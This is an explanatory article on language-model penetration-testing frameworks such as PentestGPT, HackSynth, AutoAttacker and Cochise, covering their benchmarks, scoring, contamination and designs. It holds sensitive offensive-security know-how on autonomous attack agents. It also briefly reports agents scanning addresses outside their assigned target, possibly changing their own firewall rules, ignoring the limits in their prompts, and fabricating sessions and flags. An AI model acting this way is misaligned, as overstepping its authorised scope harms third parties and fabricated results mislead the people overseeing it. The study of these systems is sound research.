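# Language-model penetration-testing frameworks, from PentestGPT to multi-agent systems

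## Penetration testing, language-model agents and how success is scored

A penetration test is a simulated attack on a computer system, authorised by its owner. Testers try to get in using the methods of a real intruder, within limits the owner sets, and then report the weaknesses they find to the owner. The work is slow and needs experts. According to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a full test costs 2,500 to 50,000 US dollars, and about 71% of projects have to fit into a single week.

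Since 2023, researchers and open-source developers have tried to hand some or all of this work to large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model cannot run a test by itself, so developers wrap it in software, called a framework, that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a control loop. They can usually replace the underlying model without changing the framework. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found 28 candidate systems from 2023 to 2025, with success rates from single digits to 80%. This spread could come from differences in the frameworks, the models, the difficulty of the targets or the leniency of the scoring, and telling these apart takes some knowledge of how the tests work.

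### The stages of a test

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 manual from the US standards agency, divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Work on language models mostly concerns discovery and attack, which researchers usually split into four stages. In reconnaissance, the testers gather information about the target, such as which machines exist and what the organisation has published about itself. In enumeration, they identify the services running on each machine, their versions and the possible ways in. In exploitation, they use a weakness to gain access. In post-exploitation, they use that access to try to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's (privilege escalation) or to reach other machines (lateral movement).

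Testers rarely go through these stages just once and in order. A successful exploit often gives only partial access, or only new information, such as a password that might also work elsewhere. NIST's diagram of the process therefore has a loop from attack back to discovery. According to the guide, testers in most tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities, because several small flaws together can give more access than any one alone.

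This is why a test combines broad and deep search. Testers first survey everything the target exposes, then pursue the most promising leads in depth. A tester who goes deep too early may spend a day trying to crack one password and miss a neighbouring service that still has its factory login, but one who only surveys never gets in. Deciding when to drop a lead is hard because testers can't tell how many more steps it will take to succeed.

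The right balance also depends on the assignment. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) contrasts three kinds of assignment. A vulnerability scan is broad, shallow and noisy, and often lists possible flaws without exploiting them. A red-team exercise pursues one goal set by the customer and tries to stay unnoticed. An internal network test, or assumed-breach test, presumes that an attacker is already inside. Its testers want to find as many vulnerabilities as possible, but they can reach many of them only by chaining earlier finds, so they need depth as well as breadth.

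### What a language model lacks and a framework supplies

A language model only takes in text and produces more text, so on its own it can propose a scan but cannot run one. It retains nothing between calls, so its plan persists only as part of the growing record fed back to it each time.

In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on practice targets, with people carrying out each suggested step and typing in the result. The models showed knowledge of the tools, read the output correctly and proposed sensible next steps. But as the conversation grew, they lost track of earlier discoveries and tended to focus on the most recent task, even when an older finding offered a better way in.

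Part of the trouble is that security tools produce a lot of text, and a model can take only a limited amount into account at once, known as its context window. Newer models have far larger windows, but this only partly helps because accuracy drops well before the window is full. In a controlled study by Deng and colleagues for their 2026 paper, accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the window was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full.

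*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) uses a general scheme in which the framework provides three parts: a decision procedure that calls the model in a loop, a set of actions the model can take, and at least one memory. From here on, "agent" means a model with its own role and context and the power to choose the next action.

The simplest agent runs an observe-think-act loop, which researchers call ReAct. The framework sends the model the goal and the record so far, and the model writes brief reasoning and one action. The framework runs that action, typically on a Linux workstation with security tools installed, appends the output to the record and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal or hits a step limit. The agent adapts well because each result can change its next action, but the loop has no separate place to keep the overall plan.

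Many frameworks therefore split the job between a planner, which keeps track of the overall test and chooses the next sub-task, and an executor, which turns that sub-task into tool calls and runs them. The executor can read pages of scanner output and pass back a summary, which keeps the planner's context short. However, the planner can't use any detail the summary leaves out.

Frameworks can also use retrieval, which looks up outside documents, such as tool manuals or vulnerability databases, and adds the relevant passages to the model's context. The common method searches for text with similar meaning. Peng and colleagues point out that this kind of search can barely distinguish two versions of the same program, even though their vulnerabilities may be completely different. Matching on exact names and versions avoids that mix-up but fails when the same product goes by another name.

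### The practice targets

Commercial tests end in confidential reports on private systems, so nearly all published evidence comes from practice targets. Most of these follow the format of capture-the-flag contests. The builder hides a secret string, called a flag, where only a successful attacker can read it, and the attacker proves success by submitting it.

VulnHub offers vulnerable virtual machines for download, and Hack The Box is a training platform with machines graded by difficulty. Each machine runs a complete operating system, usually with several network services, and the tester has to get from no access to full administrator rights. PentestGPT draws its 13-target benchmark from these two collections. Since each target is a single host, the benchmark does not test movement through a network.

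The XBOW benchmark consists of 104 web security challenges. XBOW, a company that builds an AI penetration tester, commissioned them from several testing firms. The firms received a list of vulnerability classes to cover and designed the rest themselves (Waisman, 2024, *XBOW validation benchmarks*). The challenges are short, typically taking one to three steps (Deng et al., 2026), so a high score is good evidence of technical skill with web flaws but rather poor evidence of planning. The benchmark also no longer separates the best systems, because some can now achieve a perfect score. Penetrify's *Benchmark · XBOW / XBEN* reports that a commercial engine solved all 104 challenges without seeing the source code.

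AutoPenBench has 33 tasks, with reference solutions of 3 to 19 steps. Twenty-two are teaching exercises in access control, web security, network security and cryptography. The other 11 reproduce real vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2024, including Heartbleed. Each vulnerability had to have a public exploit to be included, so these tasks measure whether an agent can recognise a known flaw and attack it with a known method. That is a large part of a tester's daily work, but it has little to do with discovering anything new.

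GOAD, short for Game of Active Directory, comes closest to a company network. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across an organisation's Windows machines. *Game Of Active Directory v2*, by the lab's creator, mayfly277, describes five Windows machines in several linked domains, which are groups of machines and accounts under common administration. An agent usually needs a chain of five to ten steps across different hosts. But GOAD has far more flaws than a well-kept network. Its own description, quoted in Ludus' *Game of Active Directory (GOAD)*, calls it "a lab with a maximum of vulns". An agent that explores without a plan is therefore much more likely to find flaws in GOAD than in a bank's network.

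None of the four includes a defender. A real test may be covert, meaning that senior management has approved it but the IT staff do not know about it, so it also checks how the staff respond (Radack, 2008, *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*). On a practice target, an agent can trigger every alarm without lowering its score. Even a passive defence can make a large difference. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that when researchers added web application firewalls, which block suspicious requests, to a set of known vulnerabilities, every agent they evaluated scored zero on the tasks that required getting past a firewall.

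The benchmarks also lack targets with no flaw. Deng and colleagues deliberately left them out of their 2023 benchmark because they wanted to measure the discovery of true vulnerabilities. As a result, the scores don't measure false alarms, and an agent that keeps trying always has a chance of succeeding. A client with a sound system needs a tester who can stop and report finding nothing. No target includes social engineering, the tricking of staff into giving away passwords or access, which is often how real intrusions begin.

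### What the numbers count

The strictest score is full compromise, which counts a run as a success only if the agent captured the flag or gained administrator rights. For GOAD, researchers usually report how many of the five hosts the agent compromised. Peng and colleagues count a success only if the submitted flag matches the preset string. This check is necessary because models sometimes output strings that only look like flags.

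All-or-nothing scoring gives an agent that failed at the last step the same score as one that failed at the first. To distinguish them, in 2023 Deng and colleagues divided their 13 targets into 182 sub-tasks, and had three certified testers attempt the targets independently to check the breakdown. AutoPenBench uses a progress rate, which is the number of milestones the agent reached divided by the total. An agent that completes six of a task's eight milestones fails the task but has a progress rate of 0.75. GPT-4o matches the agent's logs to the milestones, and people can correct its mistakes.

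Partial credit helps show where agents get stuck, but it is a bad guide to how often they finish. The survey cites a benchmark on which agents averaged 0.41 per stage, while fewer than 6% of fully autonomous runs succeeded end to end. This gap is unsurprising because a run must pass every stage to succeed. If a test had four independent stages and an agent passed each with probability 0.41, it would pass all four less than 3% of the time.

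Then there is the matter of repeated attempts. Language models are partly random, and the same agent may solve a target on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Suppose it solves a target with probability 0.4 on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Three attempts all fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.216 = 0.784. The same agent scores 40% as a mean and 78% as the best of three. The general formula is

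$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1 - (1 - p)^k,$$

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. Researchers call this measure pass@k.

The gap between the mean and best-of-three scores depends on how the chance of success varies across targets. If an agent solves half the targets with probability 0.8 and never solves the other half, its mean is again 40%, but its best-of-three score is only about 50%. Neither score can therefore be calculated from the other alone.

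"Best of three" can also mean two things: a target counts if any of three attempts solved it, or the researchers run the whole benchmark three times and report the best run. The second is much less generous. The best-known figure in this field, 91% on the XBOW benchmark for Deng and colleagues' 2026 system, is a best-of-three result with a mean of 89% and a standard deviation of 2.1 points, about what one would expect from the best of three whole runs. The choice hardly matters there. It can matter more for machines and hosts, where the paper also reports the best of three and one lucky run may add a whole host out of five. (The caption of the main results table calls all the figures means, which the text contradicts.)

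Researchers restore the target to its original state between attempts, but testers can't reset a client's live system this way, and a failed attempt may break something or alert somebody. The mean is therefore more relevant for a single real engagement.

Small samples make these results less reliable. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) uses only one to five trials per condition, so it reports only means and ranges. Providers may also change the models they host without notice. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) therefore recommends running the frameworks being compared in parallel, or as close together in time as possible, so that a model update isn't mistaken for a difference between frameworks.

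### Contamination

Hobbyists have published walkthroughs, or step-by-step solutions, for most practice machines. Language models train on much of the public internet, so an agent that appears to be working out a solution may be repeating one from its training data. GOAD has the same problem, since its creator announced a series of blog posts on how to break into it.

It is a problem if a model already knows the answer for the particular target being tested. General knowledge of vulnerabilities is acceptable, because human testers have it too and are expected to use it.

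Peng and colleagues report that, in a study of an agent called EnIGMA, the model sometimes wrote out an entire session in a single response, including the target's supposed replies, and produced file contents or even the flag without interacting with the target. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one older set of challenges, this happened in 38.4% of runs, and solutions leaked at a rate of 14.1%.

CTFusion, a study by Lee, Bae and Yun, estimated the overall effect by comparing a reused benchmark with live competitions. Agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones, according to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026). The live challenges may have been harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap. CTFusion also measured the effect more directly. It identified 71 instances of memorisation, and removing them cut the mean success rate by 29%, according to *A Survey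 of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*. Agents can also find answers during the test. Giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the flags it submitted came from published solutions.

Contamination distorts comparisons between frameworks less than comparisons between models, provided the frameworks use the same model on the same targets, because they all benefit from the same memory. A newer model has usually trained on later data, so it has had more opportunity to see walkthroughs for an old machine, and some of its apparent gain in skill could be recall.

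The most convincing remedy is a target with no published solution. Deng and colleagues entered their 2026 system in a Hack The Box season, a live competition with 13 new machines whose solutions stay unavailable until the season ends. Such a test works only once, because walkthroughs appear afterwards and later frameworks can't be compared fairly on the same machines.

XBOW commissioned original challenges and put a distinctive marker string, or canary, in the files so that model developers could find the material and filter it out of their training data. Waisman asked them to do so when XBOW published the set in November 2024. The canary works only if every developer complies and nobody posts solutions without it. Originality is a strong guarantee that models trained before publication had not seen the challenges, but a much weaker one for the models of 2026.

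Other researchers restrict themselves to vulnerabilities disclosed after a model's training cutoff, or remove identifying names from the target. Some read the logs for steps that nothing earlier in the run could have suggested, such as the use of a password the agent never found. This can reveal recall when the agent skips steps, but not when it remembers the solution and still carries out the steps needed to discover it. *Big Enough to Break Out* acknowledges that its own transcripts show how far an agent got, but not whether it reasoned its way there or remembered the solution.

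## PentestGPT and its reasoning, generation and parsing modules

Later frameworks usually borrow from PentestGPT's design or use it as a baseline. Deng and colleagues released it in 2023 and published the final paper at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024. They first studied how plain chatbots fail at penetration testing, then built three modules to address those failures.

### How plain chatbots failed

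The study used the benchmark of 13 machines: seven easy, four medium and two hard. The 182 sub-tasks are the individual steps of the known solutions, such as scanning a machine for open ports or exploiting a particular kind of flaw. The researchers gave the targets to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard through the ordinary chat interfaces. Co-author Mayoral-Vilches (2025) dates the experiments to June 2023 in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*.

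Certified penetration testers carried out the models' instructions. They had to run each command exactly as written, even when they could see that it was wrong, and report the result without comment. There were two exceptions. When a model recommended a tool with a graphical interface, the testers operated it using their own expertise and then described in text what they had done and seen. When an instruction failed only because it suited an older version of a tool, they adjusted it. The researchers told the models not to use fully automated vulnerability scanners, because they wanted to measure the models' own abilities.

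GPT-4 solved four easy machines and one medium one, and completed 95 sub-tasks (52%). Bard solved two easy machines and completed 50 sub-tasks (27%), while GPT-3.5 solved one and completed 42 (23%). No model solved a hard machine. Hard machines often contain what testers call rabbit holes, services that look vulnerable but cannot be exploited.

The models did about equally well at the first steps, each completing nine of the 12 port-scanning sub-tasks. GPT-4 did better than the others at later steps. For example, it completed seven of the 11 sub-tasks that involved searching a machine's files, while the other two models completed one each. Deng and colleagues also count reading source code among the models' strengths, but by their own figures GPT-4 completed only five of the 18 code-analysis sub-tasks, and the others completed four each.

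The researchers then sorted the causes of failure across 195 trials. They recorded 285 causes, so some trials must have failed for more than one reason. The most common was lost session context (74 cases), where the model no longer took account of an earlier result it needed. Wrong commands were second (55), some of them for tools that do not exist, and deadlocks were third (45), where the test could not progress. The models also misread scan results (40) and source code (37), or could not write a working exploit (34).

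Lost context was less dominant for GPT-4 alone, with 18 cases compared with 15 for failure to write a working exploit. Better memory could therefore fix only some of GPT-4's failures.

The models' bias towards the latest task often kept them on one service until they had nothing left to try. Deng and colleagues connect this bias with earlier research showing that language models attend mostly to the beginning and end of their input. The bias also worsens the loss of context, because output about that one service fills the conversation and pushes older findings further back.

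Many of the dead ends were attempts to guess passwords. The models suggested this 235 times when it was not part of the standard solution. GPT-4, the strongest model, did so most often (92 times). The researchers suspect that the models learned this from reports of real break-ins, where password guessing is common.

### The reasoning module and its task tree

PentestGPT's design copies how human testing teams divide their work. A lead tester keeps the overall plan and assigns tasks to other testers, who complete them and report back without needing to know the rest of the plan. Each module has its own session with the underlying model, so the details of one task do not crowd out the plan.

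The reasoning module is the planner. It maintains a record that Deng and colleagues call the pentesting task tree and define as a pair

$$T = (N, A),$$

where *N* is a set of nodes arranged as a tree and *A* assigns a set of attributes to each node. One node, the root, has no parent, and every other node has exactly one. An attribute is a name with a value, such as a status with the value "completed", and different nodes can have different attributes. The idea comes from attack trees, diagrams that testers often use to outline the possible ways into a system.

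The tree is a nested list in plain text, which a language model can read and write directly. In one example from the paper, the list begins with a completed port scan and the three services it found. Each service has its own branch. One records a success, another records a failed attempt, and the third still has unfinished tasks.

The tree addresses both main problems from the study. Several pages of scanner output take up only a few lines in it, and a lead stays listed as open however long ago the tester found it.

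The module works in four steps, each with its own set of prompts:

1. The model turns the user's goal into an initial tree, or updates the existing tree with a new result.
2. It checks that the update changed only the leaves, which are the nodes at the ends of the branches. A single action should affect only the lowest-level task it belongs to. If anything else has changed, the model has to correct the tree.
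3. It lists the open leaves that the tester could work on next.
4. It judges which of them is most likely to lead to a successful test and passes that one to the generation module.

The second step includes a check because a language model asked to change one line of a long text may alter or drop other parts. The check covers only where a change occurred, so if the model wrongly marks a promising lead as failed, the error is in a leaf and passes. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that verification may not prevent every wrong conclusion, and give this as a reason to keep a person involved.

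PentestGPT's released software may not check that new findings update only the relevant leaves. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2025) reports that PentestGPT has no function implemented to do this.

According to Peng and colleagues, PentestGPT was the first framework to use such a tree as its core planning structure. Several later frameworks, including PentestGPT v2, have their own versions.

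Deng and colleagues also considered two simpler remedies for forgetting. The first was a model with a longer context window. GPT-4 came in versions with windows of 8,000 and 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but they judged even the larger one too small because a single tool can produce thousands of tokens of output. They also expected the model to keep favouring recent text even when the whole conversation fitted. This objection has held up better than the one about size, given how much accuracy fell in partly filled windows in their own 2026 study.

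The second remedy was a vector database, which would have let the model search earlier test results by meaning. But many results differ only in small details, so searches often confused them. The researchers left this approach for future work.

### The generation and parsing modules

The generation module turns the chosen sub-task into instructions. It opens a fresh session for every sub-task, so the model works without the rest of the test in its context. The model first expands the sub-task into detailed steps, taking into account the available tools. It then converts each step into a command or, for a graphical tool, a description of what the tester should do on screen.

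The generation module uses chain-of-thought prompting, the common technique of asking a model for intermediate steps before its final answer. Deng and colleagues use it to reduce wrong commands, the second most common cause of failure in their study. The module writes the commands but does not run them.

The parsing module shortens long texts before they reach the other modules. It handles four kinds of input: the user's intentions, the output of security tools, raw web pages and source code. Each kind has its own prompts, and the user must state which kind they are entering. The researchers considered extracting the important information with fixed rules, but decided that writing rules for so many formats would take too much work.

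Users can also question the reasoning module directly through a feature called active feedback. PentestGPT copies the tree into a separate session, so the discussion doesn't change the plan unless the user explicitly asks for a change.

### One update of the tree

Deng and colleagues illustrate the process with Carrier, a medium-difficulty machine on Hack The Box. The example begins after a port scan has found three ports. The tree's only open leaf is the task of identifying the services behind them. The reasoning module selects this task, and the generation module writes a command for a standard scanner. The tester runs it and enters the output.

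The output shows that one of the services is filtered, meaning something is blocking access to it, and gives the software versions of the other two. The reasoning module records this in the tree and compares the new tree with the old one. The two open tasks are now scanning the web server and checking the remote-login service for known vulnerabilities. The model picks the web server because web services are usually more vulnerable. The generation module then suggests a common web scanner, and the cycle starts again.

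The model based this choice on a rule of thumb, which is reasonable when it has seen only two scans. Later in a test, a better choice would depend on how much effort each lead has taken and how much more it is likely to need. The tree in the example records what the tester has tried and found, but it lacks the difficulty estimate that PentestGPT v2 later added.

### Results on the benchmark

With GPT-4, PentestGPT solved six of the seven easy machines and two of the four medium ones. The table below also includes the ablation, in which the researchers removed one module at a time from the GPT-4 version.

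| Configuration | Easy machines (of 7) | Medium machines (of 4) | Hard machines (of 2) | Sub-tasks (of 182) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 87 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-3.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 138 |
| GPT-4 version without parsing | 5 | 1 | 0 | 115 |
| GPT-4 version without generation | 4 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4 version without reasoning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 74 |

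The PentestGPT abstract reports a 228.6% increase in completed sub-tasks over GPT-3.5. This figure compares PentestGPT running on GPT-4 (138 sub-tasks) with plain GPT-3.5 (42), so it reflects both the framework and the better model. Compared with the same model used alone, PentestGPT completes 58.6% more sub-tasks with GPT-4 and 19% more with GPT-3.5.

Even the 58.6% gain is uncertain, because Deng and colleagues report that plain GPT-4 completed 95 sub-tasks in the exploratory study but 87 in the later comparison. Measured against 95, the gain is 45%. *AutoPentest* (2025) overstates the gain by crediting PentestGPT with completing 111% more sub-tasks than plain GPT-4. That increase, from 27 to 57, applies only to the medium machines.

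The framework helped most on the medium machines. On the hard machines, it raised the number of completed sub-tasks only from 8 to 12 out of 34. Deng and colleagues explain that their design does not expand the model's knowledge of vulnerabilities, so it helps little on machines that require deep expertise.

The framework's benefit also depended heavily on the model. It added 51 sub-tasks to GPT-4's total but only eight to GPT-3.5's, probably because only a capable model can keep the task tree in order and choose well from it. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without the framework added 45.

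A later test supports this explanation. Nakano and colleagues ran PentestGPT on ten Hack The Box machines with 103 sub-tasks. With GPT-4, it completed 75.7% of the sub-tasks, almost the same share as on the original benchmark, but it completed only 16.5% with Gemini 1.5 and 13.5% with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. In several cases, PentestGPT kept rebuilding the tree from scratch without recording its progress. With Gemini 1.5 on one machine, it repeatedly told the tester to run a scan whose results it already had. Nakano and colleagues were proposing a rival design, but the GPT-4 result makes it unlikely that they ran PentestGPT badly.

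Hackable II, a VulnHub machine, shows how the tree can help. Getting in requires combining weaknesses in two of its services. Plain GPT-4 found the weakness in one service but did not connect it with the other. PentestGPT examined both services before exploring either in depth, identified that they gave access to the same files, and found the way in. Deng (2024), in *USENIX Security ’24 Artifact Appendix*, reports that two certified testers using PentestGPT succeeded in six of ten tests on Hackable II.

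PentestGPT also kept some of its underlying model's weaknesses. It still tried to guess remote-login passwords before looking for vulnerabilities. It could not interpret images, and it struggled to write working exploits within a few attempts, especially when they involved low-level code. It missed small clues, for instance collecting names from a website but failing to use them later in the test.

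### What each module contributed

Removing PentestGPT's reasoning module reduced sub-task completion the most, to 74 sub-tasks, or 53.6% of the full version's total. The smallest reduction came from removing the parsing module, which left 115 completed sub-tasks. Deng and colleagues call this a slight drop and explain that the 32,000-token window was large enough for most tool output. Still, the version without parsing solved six machines, compared with eight for the full version.

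Without the reasoning module, PentestGPT completed fewer sub-tasks than plain GPT-4, which has no modules and completed 87. The two remaining modules therefore made the model worse, so only part of the loss of 64 sub-tasks can be attributed to losing the task tree. According to Deng and colleagues, the generation module filled the conversation with extra steps that obscured the original context, and its prompts did not suit a system without a reasoning module.

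The version without the generation module is roughly plain GPT-4 with a tree and a parser, so it gives a better idea of what the tree does by itself. It completed 100 sub-tasks, 13 more than plain GPT-4, and solved the same number of machines. Restoring the generation module added 38 sub-tasks. Most of the gain therefore came from using the reasoning and generation modules together, with the plan in one session and the details of each task in another.

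The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. With only 13 machines, a difference of one or two could be chance. The 182 sub-tasks are also not independent, because an agent that gets stuck early on a machine usually misses all the later sub-tasks.

### Tests on live machines and contest challenges

The researchers next tried PentestGPT on ten machines then active on Hack The Box, five easy and five medium. They made five attempts at each machine and counted it as solved if at least one attempt captured the administrator's flag. PentestGPT succeeded in 17 of the 50 attempts, and OpenAI's fees came to $131.50.

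Deng and colleagues give three counts of the machines solved: four in the introduction, five in the description of the test, and six in the total row of the results table. The table's individual rows show five solved machines, four easy and one medium. The reported average cost of $21.90 per target is the total cost divided by six. Dividing by five gives $26.30 per solved machine. Neither figure includes the testers' time.

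PentestGPT made five attempts on each of the ten machines. It solved five machines at least twice each and failed all 25 attempts on the others, so success evidently depended much more on the machine than on luck. If every attempt on every machine had the same 34% chance of success, five attempts would solve a machine with probability 1 − 0.66⁵, or about 87%, and PentestGPT would have solved eight or nine of the ten.

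The second test used picoMini, a 2021 capture-the-flag contest organised by Carnegie Mellon University and the group redpwn. PentestGPT solved nine of the 21 challenges, again with five attempts at each. It solved all three web challenges and four of the six in cryptography. It did badly on compiled programs, solving one of six challenges on attacking them and none of the four on reverse engineering, which means working out how a program works without its source code. None of the challenges it solved was worth more than 250 points, while the hardest were worth 500.

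The paper also reports this score inconsistently. The introduction gives 1,500 out of 4,200, the results section gives 1,400, and the points in the table add up to 1,400 out of 5,600. Deng and colleagues rank PentestGPT 24th among 248 teams, but it worked on the challenges long after the contest had ended, so the rank is only a rough comparison with teams that competed under a time limit.

Memorised solutions are a bigger concern for picoMini than for the live machines, which were recent. By 2023, players had already had two years to publish solutions to the picoMini contest. For their own benchmark, Deng and colleagues report using machines released after 2021, which they expected to be too new for the models' training data. They also asked the models whether they knew each machine, but this is a weak check, since a model may reproduce parts of a solution without recognising the machine's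 name. Carrier, the machine in their worked example, is also much older than 2021, as players were discussing it on the Hack The Box forum in September 2018.

### What the human operator contributed

All of these results come from a person working with a program. The person runs every command, copies the output back, labels each input and describes anything that appears only on screen. They can also state their own intentions and correct the task tree. Deng adds that PentestGPT sometimes asks users to look up exploits or other information online and paste in what they find.

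It is unclear how much skill PentestGPT requires. Deng says that using it effectively requires proficient knowledge of penetration testing, but also claims that users without expert knowledge can complete a test by following its instructions. Certified testers produced the six successes in ten on Hackable II, so that result does not show what a beginner could do.

The human's role matters less when comparing PentestGPT with plain chatbots, because certified testers worked with the chatbots too. But those testers had to follow instructions strictly, while PentestGPT lets its user take part in decisions. *AutoPentest* describes PentestGPT's user as suggesting steps and pointing out relevant results. Any such help would count towards PentestGPT's score.

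In *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024), two outside researchers tested PentestGPT with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They set rules to limit bias from the human operator, but human involvement remained high, so they allowed only five attempts per task, or ten for the initial enumeration. They counted a task as a success if the model gave a correct solution within that limit.

Relying on a person also makes the process slow. *PentestAgent* (2024) compares PentestGPT with a more automated framework on Hack The Box targets, using GPT-3.5 for both. PentestGPT took 1,199 seconds to gather information and 364 seconds for exploitation, while the other framework took 220 and 172 seconds. PentestGPT was slightly faster at analysing vulnerabilities. Its times depend partly on the operator, who was a PhD student with some testing experience.

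The original results are difficult to reproduce, even though Deng and colleagues won a Distinguished Artifact Award from USENIX for the materials they released. One reason is the human operator. The models' answers also vary from run to run, and some of the machines are available only to Hack The Box subscribers. By 2024, ChatGPT no longer offered the version of GPT-4 that the researchers had used as their baseline. Deng and colleagues have since redesigned the open-source tool, which now drives a general coding agent, Claude Code or Codex, without human intervention.

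## Planner and executor frameworks that run their own commands

PentestGPT relied on a person to run every command. Several frameworks from 2024 and 2025 instead send the model's commands directly to a Linux workstation and return the output to the model. The models they were tested with, mostly GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the scores below are more outdated than the designs.

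### What changes without an operator

The model now receives the tool's own output instead of whatever a user copied or described. It gets error messages within seconds and can try again as often as the framework allows. This matters because models get many commands wrong, and few people would have the patience to relay so many errors. In Cochise, the framework that Happe and Cito built to attack GOAD, 35.9% of commands were invalid on average.

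On the other hand, nobody stops a bad command before it runs. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács report in *HackSynth* (2024) that their agent sometimes lost track of its assigned target and scanned addresses it had made up. It once unpacked large archives until its container ran out of memory. The danger grew with temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At the highest temperature, the agent consistently made its own workstation unusable before getting through 100 challenges.

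Developers therefore have to build in the restraint that an operator would have supplied. HackSynth's firewall allows contact only with the assigned target, and the framework reapplies the firewall rules before every command in case the agent has changed them. Cochise lists the permitted addresses in its prompt and stops any command after ten minutes. The time limit is also needed for programs that stop and wait for input, which a person would notice at once. A model can ignore the list in its prompt, so a framework on a live network would also need an enforced barrier.

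### HackSynth

HackSynth has two parts, a planner and a summariser. Despite its name, the planner also does much of an executor's work, because it writes each command itself. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The planner receives a summary of the test so far and returns a single command.
2. The framework runs the command and keeps only the first few hundred characters of the output.
3. The summariser receives the old summary and the shortened output, and returns a new summary.

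The cycle repeats until the agent finds the flag or has used 20 steps. The planner knows the earlier output only through this summary.

Muzsai and colleagues tested how much output to keep, using two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3-mini. On one set of challenges, the agents did best with 250 characters. Shorter extracts left out useful information, and longer ones filled the summary with irrelevant detail. They chose 500 characters for the other set, because its output usually began with standard text that was no use to the agent. The best length depends on the target, so a tester facing an unfamiliar system would have to guess it.

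The targets were 200 capture-the-flag challenges, 120 from the training site PicoCTF and 80 from a similar site, OverTheWire. They are short exercises in subjects such as cryptography, web security and basic command-line skills, not company networks. GPT-4o did best of the eight models, solving 73 challenges (36.5%), 41 from PicoCTF and 32 from OverTheWire. The best open model, Llama 3.1 70B, solved 50. GPT-4o's PicoCTF score came mostly from general skills, where it solved 23 of 34 challenges, compared with only three of 21 on web security.

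GPT-4o cost 24 cents per PicoCTF challenge, or about 70 cents per challenge solved. GPT-4o-mini cost less than 2 cents per challenge and solved 29, so it was far cheaper per challenge solved.

Extra steps helped the strong models more than the weak ones. Llama 3.1 70B was ahead of GPT-4o after three steps, but GPT-4o gained more from later steps and overtook it. Phi-3-mini gained little from more steps and tended to repeat an approach that wasn't working. The experiments compare models and settings within one design, so they don't measure how much the summariser adds to a plain observe-think-act loop.

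### AutoAttacker

Xu, Stokes and colleagues (2024), in *AutoAttacker*, divide each step among four parts and add a memory of past successes:

1. The summariser receives the previous summary and the latest output. It returns a description of the current situation, with a list of earlier actions.
2. The planner receives this description and the objective. It returns a proposed action, made up of a short plan in words, the type of command and the command itself.
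3. The experience manager receives the proposed action and returns the three most similar ones from a store of earlier successes.
4. The navigator presents all four candidates to the model, which picks one. The navigator then runs it.

To find similar actions, the experience manager converts the wording of each plan into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. It then compares two vectors *u* and *v* by their cosine similarity,

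$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is higher when the plans are closer in meaning. The reasoning behind this is that a complex attack consists of simpler ones. If the agent has already managed a simple task, it can reuse the command that worked.

Xu and colleagues tested the framework on 14 tasks in a virtual network of Windows and Linux machines, with weaknesses such as disabled antivirus software. Five basic tasks each required a single technique, and the other nine were more complex. For tasks that come after a break-in, the agent started with control of one machine.

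The researchers ran each task three times. At temperature zero, GPT-4 succeeded in 41 of 42 runs and GPT-3.5 in six, while two versions of Llama 2 never succeeded. (The paper describes GPT-4's score as perfect, but its own results include one failed run.)

These scores measure how well the systems carry out an attack more than how well they plan one, because the planner in the main comparison received a detailed objective, which in at least one task specified the tool to use. The ablation measured how much this help mattered on one task, a simulated ransomware attack, using GPT-4 with three runs per configuration.

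| Experience manager | Summariser | Objective | Successful runs (of 3) | Average interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Abstract | 3 | 7 |
| No | Yes | Abstract | 0 | – |
| No | Yes | Detailed | 3 | 15 |
| Yes | No | Abstract | 1 | 10 |
| No | No | Detailed | 2 | 15 |

The agent needed its past successes to complete the task when given only an abstract objective, but not when given a detailed one. Stored experience could therefore replace the detailed instructions in this test, but the agent had gained that experience by completing seven other tasks on the same network, including the component attacks. Gioacchini and colleagues object that such a memory makes the tasks depend on one another, so a success no longer measures how the agent would do on an isolated target.

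Filling the memory also costs money. The memory cut the cost of the ransomware task from $4.04 to $1.70, but running the five basic tasks and three complex ones with it cost $9.93, compared with $9.30 for running only the three complex tasks with detailed objectives. With the memory already filled, the three complex tasks cost $6.65, so repeating them once would more than recover the difference. The memory could therefore save money in regular tests of one company's network.

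### Cochise

Cochise separates planning from execution more strictly and uses a different model for each. Happe and Cito released it in February 2025, and a software engineering journal accepted the paper that September. Its planner keeps a task tree like PentestGPT's. One round has four steps:

1. The planner receives the old tree, a summary of the last task, and every command from that task with its full output. It returns an updated tree.
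2. In a second call, the planner receives the updated tree and returns one task, together with any context the executor will need, such as login details.
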